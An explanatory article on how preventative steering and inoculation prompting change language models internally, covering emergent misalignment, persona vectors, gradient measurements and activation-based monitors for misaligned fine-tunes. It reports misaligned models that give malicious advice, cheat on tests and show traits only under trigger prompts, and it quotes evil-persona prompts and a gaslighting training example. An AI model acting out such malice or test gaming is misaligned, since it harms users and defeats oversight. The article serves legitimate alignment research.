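# How Training With a Steering Vector or an Inoculation Prompt Changes a Language Model Internally

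## Training a model with an unwanted trait switched on

Preventative steering and inoculation prompting are two ways to fine-tune a language model on data that carries an unwanted trait and still end up with a model that rarely shows it. A trait is a general tendency in a model's answers, such as malice, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), hallucination (stating made-up facts), or a harmless habit like writing in capitals. Preventative steering switches the trait on during training by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, while inoculation prompting does so by adding an instruction to the prompt. Both methods remove the addition after training.

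Both methods appeared in 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since used inoculation prompting in training its production models (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). There is good evidence that both methods reduce unwanted traits, but researchers agree much less about how. Ordinary tests of the finished model can't answer this. A model that shows no malice may never have learned it, may have learned to suppress it, or may have learned to show it only in a context that the test leaves out. Telling these cases apart requires looking inside the model.

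### What fine-tuning changes

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on a chosen dataset, often example conversations. The training procedure scores the model by its loss, which adds up how surprising the model found each token of the example text:

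L = −Σ log p(actual next token)

The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to each weight. For each batch of examples, training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A token to which the model already assigns a probability near 1 produces almost no gradient, so it barely changes the weights. Much of the argument about the two methods depends on this fact.

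Each token has an activation at every layer, a long list of numbers (3,584 of them in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the open Alibaba model that much of this research uses). Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A list of numbers is also a point in a space with many dimensions, and some directions in that space are associated with traits. For example, activations tend to lie further along one such direction when the model gives a malicious answer than when it gives a kind one. The projection measures how far along the direction they lie. Steering means adding a multiple of a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, and the multiple is the steering strength. Adding the malice vector makes the answers more malicious, and subtracting it makes them less so.

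We can also take the derivative of the loss with respect to an activation. This activation gradient gives the direction in which changing the activation would raise the loss, and its negative gives the direction that would lower it. Training changes activations only indirectly, by updating the weights.

Most of the experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it. The model then computes with W + (α/r)BA, where r is the rank (the narrow dimension of B and A) and α sets the scale. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared the two defences using rank 64, α = 128 and three passes through the data. Everything the model learns during this training is stored in the added matrices, so it is easy to compare with the starting model, which is the instruction-tuned model before this fine-tuning.

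### Why narrow data can teach a broad trait

Fine-tuning often changes a model's behavior on subjects its training examples don't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, arguing that AI should enslave humans and giving users malicious advice. The researchers named this emergent misalignment and returned to it in a Nature paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). According to a press summary from Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o.

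*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* examines why models learn a general trait from narrow training data. It reports that a model can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is measurably more stable and more efficient. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting are both meant to keep the model from learning the general trait while it still learns what is useful, or at least narrow, in the data.

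### Preventative steering

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They first find a direction for the trait, which they call a persona vector, by comparing the model's average activations on answers that show the trait and answers that show its opposite. During fine-tuning they then add this vector to the residual stream:

h′ = h + εv

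Here h is the activation the layer would normally pass on, v is the persona vector, ε is the steering strength, and h′ is what the next layer receives. The vector stays fixed while the weights train, and adding it shifts the model's activations towards the trait on every training example. After training, the researchers run the model with its new weights but without the εv term.

Implementations differ in ways that affect the results. Grant and colleagues add the vector only at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at every token position and usually with a strength of ε = 2. In later experiments, Chen and Arditi (2025, *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*) add vectors at all layers at once. The same strength value therefore doesn't represent the same amount of steering in both set-ups.

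In follow-up experiments, Chen and Arditi taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, each rephrased into 20 short conversations. They expected that this might make the model hallucinate more, because new true facts look much like invented ones to a model. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. With preventative steering at a strength of 1.25, accuracy reached 79%, and the hallucination score was about 20 out of 100, the same as before training. Fine-tuning normally and then subtracting the vector whenever the model runs also brought hallucination back to the baseline, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%. Preventative steering did not lower scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

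In other experiments, preventative steering worked only partly. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on answers full of manipulation and cruelty, and had another model score the results for malice from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after training with neither vector nor prompt, and 33.3 with preventative steering. On a milder version of the data, the scores were 34.3 and 1.3. Raising the steering strength to 9 lowered the score on the harsher data to 2.8, but strong settings also stopped the model from learning a harmless habit, writing in capitals, from the same examples. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports even less success. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy and hallucination from between 4% and 34% in the starting models to between 89% and 100%. Preventative steering at strength 3 reduced sycophancy in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct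 to 27.9%, but left hallucination at 94.6%. Tang and Murillo's team steered one layer and trained on data meant to teach the trait, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer and trained on true facts. Either difference could explain much of the gap between their results.

### Inoculation prompting

Two groups independently developed inoculation prompting and published it in October 2025. The method changes only the prompts in the training data, not the answers. Each training pair (x, y) of prompt and answer becomes (x′, y), where x′ is the old prompt plus an instruction to show the unwanted trait. The instruction is removed after training. An earlier result on emergent misalignment suggested that this might work. When Betley and colleagues added a benign reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security, the broad misalignment did not appear.

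*Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest demonstration. The researchers took school mathematics problems in English and rewrote all the answers in capitalised Spanish, so that a typical answer ends "72 CLIPS EN TOTAL". A model trained on these data also answers unrelated questions in capitalised Spanish. In one run, the researchers put "You always respond in Spanish" before every training example, and in another they put an instruction to use capitals. They then tested each model with a neutral instruction to be helpful and concise. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model trained with the Spanish instruction answered in capitalised English 75% of the time, and the one trained with the capitals instruction answered in ordinary lower-case Spanish 96% of the time, although neither had seen such answers in training.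 Without the request to be concise, the 75% fell to 35%, so the exact wording of the test prompt matters even in this simple case.

Tan and colleagues also tried the method on emergent misalignment. They put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each example in three datasets: insecure code, answers that game their grading criteria, and statements of odd taste in art and music. The prompt sharply lowered the rate of misaligned answers in all three cases, but the models still showed the narrow behavior from their data, such as writing insecure code.

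Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time*, studied a more practical problem, programs that cheat on their tests. One training task asks for a function that finds the smallest prime divisor of a number and includes a single test, which checks that the answer for 10 is 2. The training answer is a function that always returns 2. To inoculate the model, the researchers added an instruction asking for code that passes the given test but fails on every other input. Although all the training answers in this experiment were cheats of this kind, with two of the four inoculation prompts the trained model solved more problems correctly than the starting model had. Wichers and colleagues think it learned the answer format and code syntax from the examples without learning to cheat.

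They also tested what makes a good inoculation prompt. In four settings, they measured how strongly each candidate prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training and how well training with that prompt protected the model. The correlation between the two was 0.57 for cheating on tests, 0.57 for sycophancy about mathematics, 0.90 for a false clue in restaurant reviews, and 0.69 for abusive replies on Reddit. Instructions unrelated to the behaviour, such as a ban on the programming language C#, did much worse. So the training prompt has to bring out the trait, not just differ from the test prompt. In Qwen-2-7B, a base model without instruction tuning, however, several inoculation prompts protected the model even though none produced any cheating before training.

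Inoculation prompting and preventative steering appear similar, and Wichers and colleagues suggest viewing steering as a variant of inoculation that works on activations instead of text. On the malicious data that Grant and colleagues used, the two gave nearly the same result (31.6 for prompting and 33.3 for steering), although the researchers had tuned both to impair the learning of a harmless trait about equally. The ranking varies in other experiments. Aansh Samyani (2026), in *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, found steering as good or better across several datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, Grant and colleagues measured a malice score of 0.9 with prompting and 55.8 with steering. Some of the comparisons also use little data. A commenter on Samyani's post objected that in one setting, training with neither method produced only 1.4% misaligned answers on a test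 of eight questions, which leaves little room for either method to show an effect.

### Three explanations

There are three possible explanations, which we can call relief, counter-push and conditioning. In each, "cue" means the steering vector or prompt that switches the trait on during training.

The inventors of the methods favoured relief as the explanation. With the cue in place, the model already tends to produce the trait, so it gives a higher probability to answers that show it. The trait then adds little to the loss, and the weights need not change to accommodate it. Tan and colleagues describe inoculated data as "less surprising" to the model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal version that also covers steering. If the cue raises the probability of answers with the trait by as much as the training data favour them, none of the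 trait remains to be learned.

Wichers and colleagues sketch the same idea as an equation about behaviour. Let B be the level of the trait in the starting model without the prompt, and P its level in the starting model with the prompt. Let D be the level in the training data, and A the level in the trained model once the prompt has gone. Then

A − B = k(D − P)

The term in brackets is the gap that training has to close, and k is the share of the change that carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. In an invented example, the trait scores 90 in the training data and 20 in the starting model, or 60 when the prompt asks for it. If k is 1, training adds 30 points, and the finished model scores 50 without the prompt. A stronger prompt that brings the starting model to 90 leaves no gap, so the finished model stays at 20. The researchers tested the equation with GPT-4.1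 mini on traits such as brevity and playfulness. They found that k was close to 1 in most cases and a little lower where the changes were large. They present the equation as a rough guide, and it assumes that training fully matches the data.

Relief predicts that training changes the model very little along the trait direction. When the cue is removed after training, the projection should be near its level in the starting model. The trained model should also show roughly as much of the trait with the cue as the starting model did with the same cue. Relief further predicts that adding the cue should lower the loss on the trait-bearing data, which researchers can check before any training.

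Counter-push begins when the cue, whether a vector or a prompt, makes the model more malicious than the training answers are. The model can then lower its loss by becoming less malicious, so training changes the weights to counteract the cue, and this change remains after the cue is removed. In the equation, P is larger than D, so the trait ends up below where it started. Wichers and colleagues call this overinoculation and saw one instance. Grant and colleagues similarly describe strong preventative steering as a vector that "supplies more activation along v than the data call for". The projection of the activations, measured without the cue, should therefore fall below the starting model's level.

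Some of the behavioural results are hard to explain by relief alone. Chen and Arditi applied preventative steering while fine-tuning on correct medical answers, which do not teach sycophancy or hallucination, so the data contained no unwanted trait for the vector to account for. The starting model showed a little of both traits, and after training both scores were close to zero. Grant and colleagues further trained an already malicious model on the same data that had made it malicious. With the steering vector, its trait score ended 61.0 points lower than after undefended training. With inoculation prompts drawn from a set of three, the difference was 0.7 points. In a milder version of the experiment, a single fixed prompt lowered the score by 4.8 points relative to undefended training, while the steering vector lowered it by 28.2.

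In conditioning, the model learns the trait in full but shows it only when the cue is present. This can happen when every training example with the trait includes the cue, because the data then doesn't show how the model should behave without it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes inoculation as a learned association between the trait and the prompt, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned to show the trait only when a trigger is present. In the equation, k is then small, because the model changes a good deal under the prompt but little of that change appears without it.

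Conditioning and relief both predict a projection close to the starting level when the cue is absent, but their predictions differ when the cue returns. Most starting models would follow an inoculation prompt to some degree anyway, so a trained model turning malicious when told to be malicious is weak evidence of a conditional trait. Better evidence would be a stronger response than the starting model's under the same prompt, or a response to a prompt that has no such effect on the starting model. Tan and colleagues found a possible example when the harmless line "You write secure code" brought back misaligned answers in a model inoculated on insecure code.

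The three explanations can all be true at once. A weak vector might remove the need for the weights to learn the trait, while a strong one trains them to counteract it, and the balance could shift as the weights adapt to the cue during training. A model could also suppress malice on ordinary prompts and still have learned it for prompts that resemble its training. A single measurement can therefore mislead. For example, a projection would match its starting level if the weights had learned nothing about the trait, but also if they had learned some of it and an equal amount of resistance to it.

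## Finding and reading a trait direction

To determine whether training moved a model along a trait direction, researchers must choose the direction, where in the model to measure it, and another model to compare against. The same model can look changed or unchanged depending on these choices.

### Building a persona vector

Most research on preventative steering uses persona vectors, and Grant and colleagues describe in detail how to find them. To find a direction for malice, they ask Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions that allow a malicious answer. The model answers each question twice, under different system prompts (instructions placed ahead of the conversation). One prompt begins "You are an evil assistant" and continues with one of five more detailed instructions. The other is "You are a helpful assistant." Another model scores both answers for malice, and the researchers keep the pair only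 if the "evil" answer scores at least 50 out of 100 and the "helpful" one scores less than 50.

They then record the model's activations on these answers, average them over the tokens of each answer (leaving out the prompt), and average again over all the answers on each side. The persona vector is the difference:

v = mean(malicious answers) − mean(ordinary answers)

This gives one vector for each layer. Both sets of answers come from the same questions, so much of what is particular to a question cancels out. The scoring removes answers where the model refused to play the part. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) applied a similar recipe to models early in their training and also had to discard answers that made no sense.

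The subtraction can't separate malice from other traits that come with it, so if the malicious answers are also blunter, the vector will contain some bluntness. The vector also depends on the comparison answers. Grant and colleagues use ordinary helpful answers, while Moskvoretskii and colleagues use answers from a prompt that suppresses the trait, so their vector runs from harmless to malicious rather than from ordinary to malicious.

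### A worked example

Suppose activations had three numbers instead of 3,584. The average activation is (5, 2, 2) over the malicious answers and (2, −2, 2) over the ordinary ones, so v = (3, 4, 0). The length of v is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing v by 5 gives the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

Next, we give the same neutral questions to the starting model and to a fine-tuned version of it. Their average activations are (2, 1, 3) and (5, 4, 7). The projection multiplies each activation by u, number by number, and adds up the results:

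starting model: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2.0

fine-tuned model: 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 7 = 6.2

Fine-tuning has shifted the model by 4.2 along the trait direction. The third number rose the most of the three, but it doesn't affect the projection because the third entry of u is zero. A model can therefore change a lot without moving along the trait direction.

The length of v doesn't affect the projection, but it matters for steering because a longer vector changes the activations more at the same strength. In this example, a strength of 2 adds 2v = (6, 8, 0) to every activation and raises the projection by 10, more than twice the shift from fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the strength as a fraction of the average length of the activations at that layer.

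### Comparing a misaligned model with its starting model

A persona vector comes from a model that is following an instruction to be malicious, and a model that fine-tuning has made malicious could differ from it. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, therefore took their direction from models that were already misaligned. As Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they contrasted such a model with its own starting model:

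d = mean(misaligned fine-tune) − mean(starting model)

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) describes the method a little differently, as a difference of means over the misaligned model's activations. Anything that fine-tuning added to all the model's answers cancels out if both averages come from the fine-tuned model, but stays in the direction if one comes from the starting model.

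Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of harmful data had nearly the same misalignment direction. They compared the directions using the cosine, the inner product of two unit vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine was above 0.8 at all but four layers. Removing the direction at every layer of one model cut its rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

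Li and colleagues showed that this agreement has limits. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but the average between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Format seems to explain part of the difference. When the researchers rewrote the medical advice as programming tasks and trained a Qwen model on each version, the two directions had a cosine of only 0.46. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

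A direction taken from a misaligned model may reflect the model's training data as well as its misalignment. For researchers comparing several differently trained models, a direction found before any of that training is safer to use.

### Keeping the words the same

Nadaf's own method does this and also controls for wording. A persona vector is computed from malicious and ordinary answers that use different words, so the activations reflect those words as well as the trait. Nadaf uses contrastive teacher forcing, in which the model reads the same answer twice and only the description of the speaker changes.

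Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first answers a question under a neutral system prompt. It then reads this answer twice without generating anything, once after a description of the speaker as "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after a description of a careful and helpful writer. At each layer, Nadaf subtracts the average activation over the answer tokens in the careful reading from the average in the reckless one. Nadaf checks that the answer tokens are identical in both readings, so the difference can't come from what the answer says.

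Nadaf did this with 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code). Each question gave one difference vector at each of 24 middle layers, for a total of 288 per domain. Singular value decomposition then found the perpendicular directions that account for the most of these vectors' combined squared length. Nadaf kept the top four, which span a four-dimensional ("rank 4") subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activation space.

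If the four domains share a representation of reckless speakers, their subspaces should overlap. Nadaf measures the overlap of subspaces a and b as

overlap = (1/4) Σ cos² θᵢ

where θ₁ to θ₄ are the angles between the two subspaces. The result is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average over the six pairs of domains was 0.513, with every pair between 0.479 and 0.545. Two random subspaces of this size would overlap by about 4/5120, or 0.00078, so the measured figure is 657 times the random level.

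That ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because random subspaces in so large a space hardly overlap. When Nadaf repeated the procedure with descriptions of writing style, such as formal and casual, the domains overlapped even more, at 0.801. With descriptions of different subjects, the overlap was 0.455. A comparison between kinds of contrast is more informative, because it tests whether the reckless-speaker subspace is just a style subspace. For this comparison, Nadaf combined the four domains into one eight-dimensional subspace for each kind of contrast. The speaker subspace had an overlap of 0.182 with the style subspace and 0.097 with the subject subspace, so most of it lies outside both. An overlap of 0.182 is still more than a hundred times the random level, which suggests that the model also associates reckless speakers with a somewhat different writing style.

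All of this comes from a single model. The two descriptions also differ in wording and sometimes in length, and matching the answers does not control for these differences. The method shows only that the activations reflect what the prompt says about the speaker, not that the model would behave recklessly.

### Layer, token and system prompt

Even with a fixed recipe, the result depends on the layer researchers apply it to. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) steered each model at several layers and looked for one where steering changed the traits clearly without making the answers incoherent. For Qwen2.5-7B, layers 14 and 16 did about equally well, and they chose 16 because its answers were more coherent. Grant and colleagues use layer 20 of the same model. When Nghiem and colleagues tried to detect misalignment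 from other layers, the results barely changed in Llama and Gemma models but got worse in Mistral and Qwen. Activation sizes also varied by a factor of about 80 between their four models, so they divided every shift by the length of the starting model's average activation before comparing models.

The projection measures different things at different tokens. An average over the answer includes the effect of the words the model has just written, so a model that writes malicious sentences may project further along the malice direction partly because those sentences are in its context. Nghiem and colleagues avoid this by measuring at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins, but the projection there depends on how the prompt happens to end. Li and colleagues averaged over the answer for this reason, because they were studying the effect of adding random tokens to the end of a question.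 To compare two models on equal terms, we can run both on the same fixed answers.

The system prompt can also change a reading. Some chat models insert a default system prompt when the user gives none, so a test with "no system prompt" may still contain one. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) averaged over four neutral system prompts and a run with none to locate a model's ordinary assistant behaviour, which makes the result less dependent on one wording. The system prompt matters more for defended models, because Grant and colleagues found that changing it after training removed most of the malice that had survived the defence. A projection taken under an unfamiliar system prompt could similarly make the trait look weaker than it is under the training prompt.

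The wording of the prompts used to build the direction has a smaller but not negligible effect. Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reword all their prompts without changing the meaning. The new directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with the old ones, and the lowest was 0.65, for power-seeking in Qwen. Their system for detecting misaligned models still ranked the models almost as well, but at the original threshold it missed 8.8% of the misaligned cases instead of 1.8%. Projections are therefore safer for comparing models under one set-up than for judging a single model against a fixed threshold.

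### Choosing the reference model

In the worked example, the fine-tuned model had shifted by 4.2 from its starting model. Suppose that the fine-tuning data were cruel answers to medical questions. We could train a third model, from the same starting model, on kind, correct answers to the same questions. If its average activation is (4, 2, 7), its projection is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0, so it has shifted by 2.0 without learning any cruelty. We can therefore attribute only the remaining 2.2 of the first model's shift to the cruel content of the answers.

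Subtracting a starting model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version leaves the subject and format of the training data mixed in with the trait. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared fine-tuned models with their starting models on the first five tokens of unrelated web text, and found that the average difference revealed the subject of the training data. One model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. When the researchers added the difference to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista, it pitched high-growth stocks.

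Nghiem and colleagues tested how large this effect is for trait directions. They took questions about extreme sports that came with dangerous advice, had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each, and trained four models on each set. They then measured the total shift along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. In Llama and Qwen, safe training produced 72% and 65% as much shift as dangerous training. But models trained on the safe answers gave misaligned answers less than 0.5% of the time, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for those trained on the dangerous ones. Comparing each trained model only with the starting model could therefore have suggested that safe training had taught much of the trait. The pattern of shifts across the seven directions still distinguished the two kinds of training, even where the total shift did not.

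A benign fine-tune on the same questions is therefore a better reference for measuring what the bad answers taught the model. It also needs checking, because it may not be benign. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports an average change in behaviour close to zero (−0.023) across 104 such control models, but one of them, a Ministral model trained on secure code, scored 0.275. No other control exceeded 0.090.

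Researchers still need the starting model to decide between relief and counter-push, because a defended model's projection should end near its starting level under relief and below it under counter-push. They also need a model trained on harmless answers to the same questions, because if that training lowers the projection too, a low reading in the defended model isn't good evidence of counter-push.

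### Testing a direction by removing and adding it

A direction that separates malicious from ordinary answers may still have no effect on behaviour. The usual test is to change it and see what the model does. Removing a direction means subtracting an activation's projection along it:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

In the worked example, removing the component along u changes the fine-tuned model's activation from (5, 4, 7) to (1.28, −0.96, 7). If the direction carries the trait, this should weaken the trait. Adding the direction to the activations of a model without the trait should make the trait appear, and adding more of it should make the trait stronger.

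Both tests need a comparison with random directions, since any large disturbance can make a model behave strangely. Researchers compare an added vector with a random vector of the same length, and a removed subspace with a random subspace that has the same number of dimensions. They also check that the answers stay coherent, because a judge can mistake garbled text for a change in the trait.

Nadaf ran both tests on the reckless-speaker directions, using versions from three layers. Adding them to the original model raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4% as the strength increased, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. Removing the directions from an already misaligned model while it was answering reduced its misalignment by 36%, with an uncertainty range of 17% to 52%. Removing random directions didn't reduce it. (Nadaf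 also removed the directions during training, in a separate experiment.) The directions can produce misalignment, but they account for only about a third of it in a model that has already learned it, at least by this removal test.

Removing random directions is a weak control for removing the trait directions. A few random directions out of 5,120 carry very little of any activation, so deleting them changes almost nothing. Directions that the model uses heavily carry much more, and deleting them could cause damage unrelated to the trait. Nadaf acknowledges that it would be fairer to remove directions that carry as much of the activation as the trait directions do, but did not run that test. The reckless-speaker directions also overlap considerably with the direction that Lu and colleagues found for ordinary assistant behaviour, with an average cosine of 0.565, so they may partly control how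 closely the model keeps to its usual role.

Passing the addition test also doesn't show that researchers have found the one right direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from a model that had completed only about 0.2% of its initial training. These vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those extracted at the end of that training, yet they still steered the finished model. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to an effective direction pushes the model 30% as far along that direction as an equally long vector aligned with it, which may be enough if the vector is long.

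*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering it with an honesty vector from the original model lowered the rate to between 21% and 24%, depending on the steering method. The paper concluded that fine-tuning had not rotated the honesty direction. This result shows that the old vector still works, but the early persona vectors also worked after the direction had changed a great deal. To measure rotation, researchers would have to extract the direction again from the fine-tuned model and compare it with the original.

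### From projections to behaviour

Chen and colleagues found that the projection correlates with behaviour after fine-tuning. The further fine-tuning had shifted a model along a persona vector, the more strongly the model tended to show the corresponding trait. They also used projections to predict a model's behaviour from the prompt it had received, but this result is weaker because much of the correlation came from differences between types of prompt.

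A correlation across fine-tuned models helps rank them, but predictions about any one model can still be wrong. Nghiem and colleagues used the shift along a malice vector to predict which models, at various points in training, gave misaligned answers more than 6% of the time. The method missed 3.7% of the misaligned cases and wrongly flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. Using all seven of their directions with a more flexible statistical method cut the false alarm rate to 2.0%. Predicting how malice varies between versions of the same question is even harder. Across six tests in which Li and colleagues reworded questions or added random tokens, the correlation between malice and the projection on a misalignment direction ranged from −0.06 to 0.69.

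The correlation also doesn't show that the shift caused the behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that negative traits tend to move together, so a shift along the malice vector might accompany another change that contributes more to the behaviour. The correlation describes an average over the prompts the researchers tested, and a trait that appears only under certain conditions might not appear on any of them.

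Finally, a relationship found in one group of models may not hold in another. Nghiem and colleagues fitted their system to models that were well-behaved before fine-tuning, and it failed on models that were already misaligned. Defended models also learn under unusual conditions, so the same projection could correspond to more or less of the trait than it does after undefended training. Researchers therefore also have to check how defended models behave.

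## How each method changes the training signal along the trait direction

Relief and counter-push predict different training signals, which researchers can measure before training. Under relief, the cue leaves less of the trait to learn, so the signal along the trait direction should shrink towards zero. Under counter-push, the cue supplies more of the trait than the data contain, so the signal should reverse and push activations against the trait. Grant and colleagues measured this signal for both steering vectors and inoculation prompts.

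### Measuring the signal

The negative of the activation gradient is the direction in which training would move an activation if it could move it directly. Grant and colleagues compare it with the trait direction v, using the cosine averaged over the tokens of the training answers:

C = average of cos(−∂L/∂h, v)

A positive C means the training signal pushes activations further along the trait direction (amplifying), and a negative C means it pushes them back (attenuating).

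In the earlier three-number example, the trait direction was u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose the negative gradient at one token is (1, 0.5, −2). Its inner product with u is 1.0 and its length is about 2.29, so the cosine is 0.44. If a steering vector changed the negative gradient to (−1, −0.5, −2), the cosine would be −0.44. The third number would still be −2, so the signal can stay strong in other directions even when its cosine with u changes sign.

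Real values are much smaller. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017, positive or negative, so a single token's cosine means little. Averaging over thousands of tokens mostly cancels random values and preserves a consistent push. However, the average gives a token with almost no gradient the same weight as one with a large gradient.

### Making the two defences comparable

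The main experiment uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 4,681 malicious answers that the same model wrote when instructed to be evil. In one example, a user asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, and the answer recommends gaslighting and isolating that person. Preventative steering adds the malice vector at layer 20 of 28 with strength 2. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses the same layer for this model, because steering worked best there in the original tests, and tries strengths of 1 and 5. Inoculation adds one of three malicious instructions, chosen at random, to the start of the user's message in each training example.

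Any comparison depends on how strong each defence is. To compare them at similar strengths, Grant and colleagues measured how much each one suppressed a harmless habit. They rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters, so the model could learn both malice and capitalisation from the same examples. An ideal defence would prevent only the malice. Without a defence, 99.4% of the letters in the trained model's answers were capitals. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of inoculation prompts that preserved at least half of this capitalisation. One prompt left 2.4% capitals, two left 3.6%, and three left 54.8%. The closest steering strength was 2, which left 50.8%, while strength 3 left only 11.5%. An earlier version of the work used strength 1.5 and five prompts without giving a reason, so its figures differ.

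This procedure makes the comparison fairer, but it also weakens the inoculation in these experiments. Most other researchers use one fixed prompt. On the ordinary malicious data, the malice score was 1.7 with one prompt, 31.6 with three and 75.7 with ten. The match is also based on a single harmless habit, and another habit might have led to different settings.

### The signal before training

Grant and colleagues measured the cosine on 200 training examples, using the model before fine-tuning. It was 0.0122 with no defence, so ordinary training would push activations towards malice. It was −0.0214 with the steering vector and 0.0023 with the inoculation prompts. Neutral prompts, such as a request to avoid taking sides, gave 0.0145, so extra text in the prompt doesn't weaken the signal unless it relates to the trait. The pattern was the same when the researchers computed the loss only on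 the answers and not on the users' messages (0.0117 with no defence, −0.0173 with steering and 0.0018 with inoculation).

For this trait and model, steering seems to make training push against the trait direction, while inoculation seems to relieve the pressure to move along it. The near-zero signal under inoculation fits the suggestion by Tan and colleagues that an inoculation prompt narrows the gap that training has to close. Conditioning is harder to test this way, because a model could learn to be malicious after certain prompts through changes in other directions.

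The same measurement helps explain why steering reduces malice that a model already has, while inoculation barely does. Grant and colleagues took a model they had already trained on the milder malicious data and measured the signal on those data again. With no defence, the cosine was −0.0039, compared with 0.0141 in the original model, so there was almost nothing left to learn in that direction. Six inoculation prompts, each used alone, moved the cosine to between −0.0062 and −0.0139, and the steering vector moved it to −0.0414. The vector creates a new error for training to correct, while a prompt can only reduce whatever loss remains.

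### Why a random vector does not protect

A random vector of the same length as the malice vector produced a larger attenuating signal along its own direction than the malice vector did along its own. But the model trained with the random vector still showed 98% of the malice that undefended training produced.

A standard approximation shows where the push-back comes from. If g(h) is the activation gradient at activation h, then adding a small multiple of v changes it to roughly

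g(h + εv) ≈ g(h) + εHv

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the activation. Along v, the negative gradient therefore changes by −ε(v · Hv). This is an attenuating change whenever the loss curves upwards along v. A large displacement in almost any direction makes text harder to predict, so upward curvature is common and has nothing to do with traits.

Unlike the malice direction, a random direction has a training signal close to zero before the vector is added, so a random vector has no amplifying signal to reverse. The model learns to offset the vector during training, and removing the vector then leaves the activations displaced in a direction unrelated to malice. The signal along the malice direction remains amplifying. In three other models trained with random vectors, the cosine with the malice direction was between 0.0125 and 0.0184.

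A negative cosine under steering is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem, because a strong enough vector would produce one along almost any direction. The more informative finding is that the malicious data push the model along this particular direction and the vector acts against that push.

### How the signal changes during training

The figures so far describe only the start of training. Grant and colleagues repeated the measurement on copies of each model saved during training, using 100 examples. From the start of training to the end, the cosine went from −0.0226 to −0.0040 in the steering run (with the vector present), from 0.0122 to −0.0041 in the undefended run, and from 0.0016 to −0.0047 in the inoculation run (with the prompts present). All three runs ended at nearly the same slightly negative value, as each model came to fit the data under its own training conditions.

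The behaviour changed on a matching schedule. With steering, the malice score jumped early in training and then stayed level, which fits a push-back that is strongest at the start, whereas with inoculation it rose gradually throughout.

When the researchers measured the steered model without its vector, the cosine was 0.0308, up from 0.0122 in the starting model, so the signal towards malice was more than twice as consistent. The weights had adapted to the vector, so removing it left the activations further from what fitting the malicious data requires. If someone later fine-tuned this model on the same data without a defence, the first steps would point more clearly towards malice than they would have in the starting model. The model wouldn't necessarily learn malice faster, because the cosine doesn't measure the size of the gradient.

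### Other traits and other models

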